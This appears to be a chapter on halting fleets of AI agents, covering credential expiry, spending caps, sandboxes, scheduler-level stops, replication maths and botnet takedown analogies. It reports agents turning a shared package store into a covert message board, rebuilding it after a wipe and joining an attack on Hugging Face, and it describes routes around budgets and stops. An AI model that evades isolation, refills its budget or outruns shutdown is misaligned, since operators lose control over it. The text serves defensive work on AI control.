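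Queued jobs can run after the agents' credentials have expired. An agent might submit a job at 12:04 that is scheduled for 18:00. If the queue checks the credential only when it accepts the job, the job will run almost six hours after the last credential has expired. If 2% of the 1,000 agents each leave one such job, 20 jobs will run late. The queue therefore has to check permission again just before it runs each job, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends for every privileged action.

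Expiry also doesn't stop work that needs no credential. An agent running on a computer it fully controls can keep calculating, writing files and running programs there, much as an excluded robot can keep flying.

### Stopping halfway through a transaction

A software agent can wait indefinitely without using up a battery, but pausing it can still be unsafe because it may have left a change in the world half-finished. An agent moving money, for example, might have withdrawn it from one account but not yet paid it into the other. If each of 1,000 agents spends 5% of its time in the middle of such an operation, stopping them all at once leaves about 50 operations incomplete.

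A soft stop for software agents would refuse new operations at once but give agents a short time to finish or reverse those already under way. For example, the operator could immediately revoke each agent's permission to start payments but let it reverse existing ones for another minute. Alternatively, a separate program could undo the agent's work from a log of completed steps, which requires no judgement from the agent. This is also safer if the agent is compromised, because it could otherwise use the extra minute to do more harm.

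Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio before its owner can react. A hard stop between two such actions does no harm, but neither kind of stop can undo an action already taken.

Restarting can also be dangerous. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, resuming after a pause reran the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action completed before the pause happened twice. If that action was a payment, the customer would pay twice. Three other frameworks kept the completed work. Before releasing a latched stop, an operator therefore needs to know which steps each agent has finished, just as a drone crew needs to know where every drone has landed.

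### Compute and spending limits

An agent has no battery, but each use of a model costs money, and an operator can cap that spending. If each action costs two cents, an agent with a $10 limit can take 500 actions, which last just under 17 minutes at one every two seconds. Stanford Law School's review recommends limiting how often agents act and how much they spend, to contain the damage before anyone needs a kill switch.

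Unlike a battery, a budget doesn't drain while the agent waits. An agent can schedule itself to wake up next month with all its money left, so the operator should also set a fixed deadline, like the timer that keeps counting while a quadcopter sleeps on the ground.

Budgets are also easy to refill. If each agent gets a fresh $10 when it restarts, a fleet that restarts its members can spend without limit. A single budget of $10,000 for the whole task prevents this, provided that sub-agents draw on it too. An agent that obtains a payment card or somebody else's account can keep running after its budget is spent, just as a stray drone can keep flying if it finds a compatible charger.

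The billing system may lag behind the spending. At these invented prices, 1,000 agents spend $600 a minute, so if the system totals their use only every five minutes, the fleet can overshoot its limit by $3,000 before it is stopped. The model server can avoid this by reserving the cost of each request against the limit before it runs the model.

The amount an agent spends is also a weak measure of the harm it can do. A quadcopter uses energy to travel, so its battery limits how far away it can crash, but a software agent can delete a database with a single action that costs two cents. A spending limit bounds how long an agent runs but does little to restrict what it can do in that time.

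### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. The operator lists the outside services the agent may contact, and the network blocks everything else. A sandbox is the counterpart of a geofence, and it works best outside the agent's own program, as NASA's Safeguard worked outside the autopilot.

In August 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for research jobs that run code written by its models. It designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes sandboxes the main containment measure during research, before a model is used internally and then publicly. A Japanese report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026),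 adds that models train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

As a robot approaches its fence, its software can calculate the braking distance and turn it around, and a robot that does cross is still only a few metres outside. A software agent can send a password or a file through a gap in its sandbox in a single message, without warning, and stopping the agent won't bring the data back. The boundary therefore has to block the message before it leaves. An automatic stop after the crossing limits what happens next.

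Agents can also get around isolation through services they are permitted to use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills in runs where the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Zhan and colleagues recount that the agents all had legitimate access to a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, which required no extra permission. The limits on their access were set in the wrong place, as the fence was at the Orlando drone show.

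### Agents that start again

Monitoring had flagged those agents' activity, but staff didn't see its significance and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the package store, but newly started agents built another message board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

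The share of members halted, h(t), is a usable measure for robots because the size of the swarm, N, stays fixed. In a software fleet, N can grow while the operator is counting. If the operator kept using the original N, halting all of the original agents would give h(t) = 1 even if agents started since were still running.

Agents don't have to copy themselves for this to happen. Schedulers commonly restart jobs that fail, because most failures are accidents. To such a scheduler, an agent that the operator has killed may look like one that has crashed. Bitcraze's drones would have a similar problem if their charging pads lost power. The stop therefore has to latch in the scheduler, and the order of steps matters:

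1. Block new agents from starting.
2. Refuse credentials and model output to every job that belongs to the task.
3. Stop the running agents and their programs.
4. Clear the queues, schedules and shared files from which a new agent could pick up the old work.

If the operator starts with the third step, the scheduler may replace agents as fast as the operator stops them.

After the attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, instead of stopping individual agents. It then checked each kind of job separately before letting it resume. The pause also halted healthy work, but it would have covered any newly started job of the same kind.

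Agents that can copy themselves without the operator's scheduler would be much harder to stop. The Berkeley profile includes self-replication among the risks of agents, and the speed of the stop then matters a great deal. Suppose the number of agents doubles every D minutes, and every S minutes the operator finds and removes a fraction r of them. The fleet shrinks only if

r > 1 − 2^(−S/D)

If the agents double every 10 minutes and the operator sweeps every 30, each sweep has to remove more than 87.5% of them to reduce their number. If the operator sweeps every minute, removing about 7% is enough. This assumes that copies have unlimited computers and credentials. On a company's own machines, a central check on model use denies copies both. The July incident is evidence of how quickly new agents can resume old work, but the public account describes newly started agents, not agents that copied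 themselves to other people's computers.

### Stopping only the affected agents

Halting an entire fleet because one agent made a mistake can interrupt useful work by the others. The robot methods for excluding a bad member only partly carry over. A swarm that ignores a robot sending false information loses one source of information, but in a software fleet, other agents may already have acted on the bad agent's output or be about to.

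Zhan and colleagues tested this on a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a wrong entry, and the assistant used it to control a desk lamp. Another agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. In the harder version of the test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work. These are averages over five runs:

| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Commands from the healthy agent |
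|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule failed because the assistant had already read it, but worked perfectly when the alert came earlier. Airlock records which agent has read what, so it can trace the error forwards and stop only the actions the error has reached. In this test, stopping the team protected the lamp equally well but shut down the assistant. Airlock's more selective setting let the assistant keep answering questions, though its answers were still based on the bad schedule.

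The system also has to consider whether a stop can arrive in time. It counts on an order only if

t_now + β + L < d

where L is the usual time for an order to reach the computer concerned, β is a small allowance for planning, and d is the time at which the harmful action could happen. This plays the part of the braking distance in a geofence. With L at 0.4 seconds and β at 0.05, the system can't count on stopping an action due in 0.3 seconds. The first avoidable lamp command was typically 7.6 seconds away, so there was time even though one order in 100 to the busiest computer took 2.3 seconds or longer.

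Airlock is designed for faulty agents and agents misled by bad input. Zhan and colleagues assume that no agent tries to evade the system, and they trust the operating system and the software that enforces the stops. If an attacker controlled those, the record of which agents had read what would be as unreliable as a compromised quadcopter's report that it had landed.

### Fleets on other people's machines

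An operator cannot use a scheduler or hypervisor to halt agents that run on thousands of strangers' computers. The closest precedent is the botnet, a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software without the owners' knowledge. Criminals controlled early botnets from a few servers, and police could stop a botnet by seizing its servers. Criminals responded with peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected computers relay commands and lists of neighbours to one another, much as robots spread a command by gossip.

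In 2013, the computer scientists Christian Rossow, Dennis Andriesse and colleagues estimated the size of all 11 peer-to-peer botnets then active, some of which contained more than a million computers. Researchers can query each infected computer for its neighbours, then query those neighbours, but home routers and firewalls hide most of the machines from this method. The team found many more by placing its own computers in the networks and waiting for others to contact them. An operator trying to establish what share of a scattered agent fleet has halted would have the same trouble determining N.

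GameOver Zeus was one of the most resilient botnets. Criminals used it to steal banking passwords, and the US Justice Department estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused over $100 million in losses. A computer that lost touch with its neighbours generated a list of 1,000 web addresses each week and tried them until it found one where the criminals had left new instructions. In the terms used for robots, the botnet was fail-operational and had no lease.

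The criminals also signed their commands with a private key, and infected computers ignored any command without a valid signature. Investigators who had worked out the whole protocol therefore still couldn't order the botnet to shut down. Signatures protect a robot swarm's stop command from forgers in the same way.

The investigators instead attacked the lists of neighbours, which were not signed. In June 2014, police from more than ten countries, together with security companies and researchers, filled those lists with the addresses of computers they controlled, so the infected machines lost contact with each other. At the same time, a US court order let the authorities take over or block the backup web addresses. If they had done only one of these things, the criminals could have regained control through the other route.

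The Justice Department reported in July that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with its substitute server. But the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. The rest still had the malicious software on them. Its operators could no longer reach it, but the computers' owners or internet providers had to remove it. That month, security researchers found a new version that had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied only on generated web addresses.

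Police can do more when they capture the means of giving orders. In January 2021, they seized the servers of another botnet, Emotet, and used them to distribute an update that removed the malware from infected computers in April. This is a reason to keep a legitimate fleet's stop key where the operator's colleagues, or a court, can reach it if the operator can't act.

Botnet software is small and can run on almost any computer, but an agent needs a capable AI model, which requires expensive processors or paid access to somebody else's. If a fleet relies on a hosted model, the provider can refuse its requests, wherever the agents are running. If the agents have their own copies of a model, the people trying to stop them have to find the machines and persuade each owner or hosting company to switch them off, unless the agents' credentials and money run out first.
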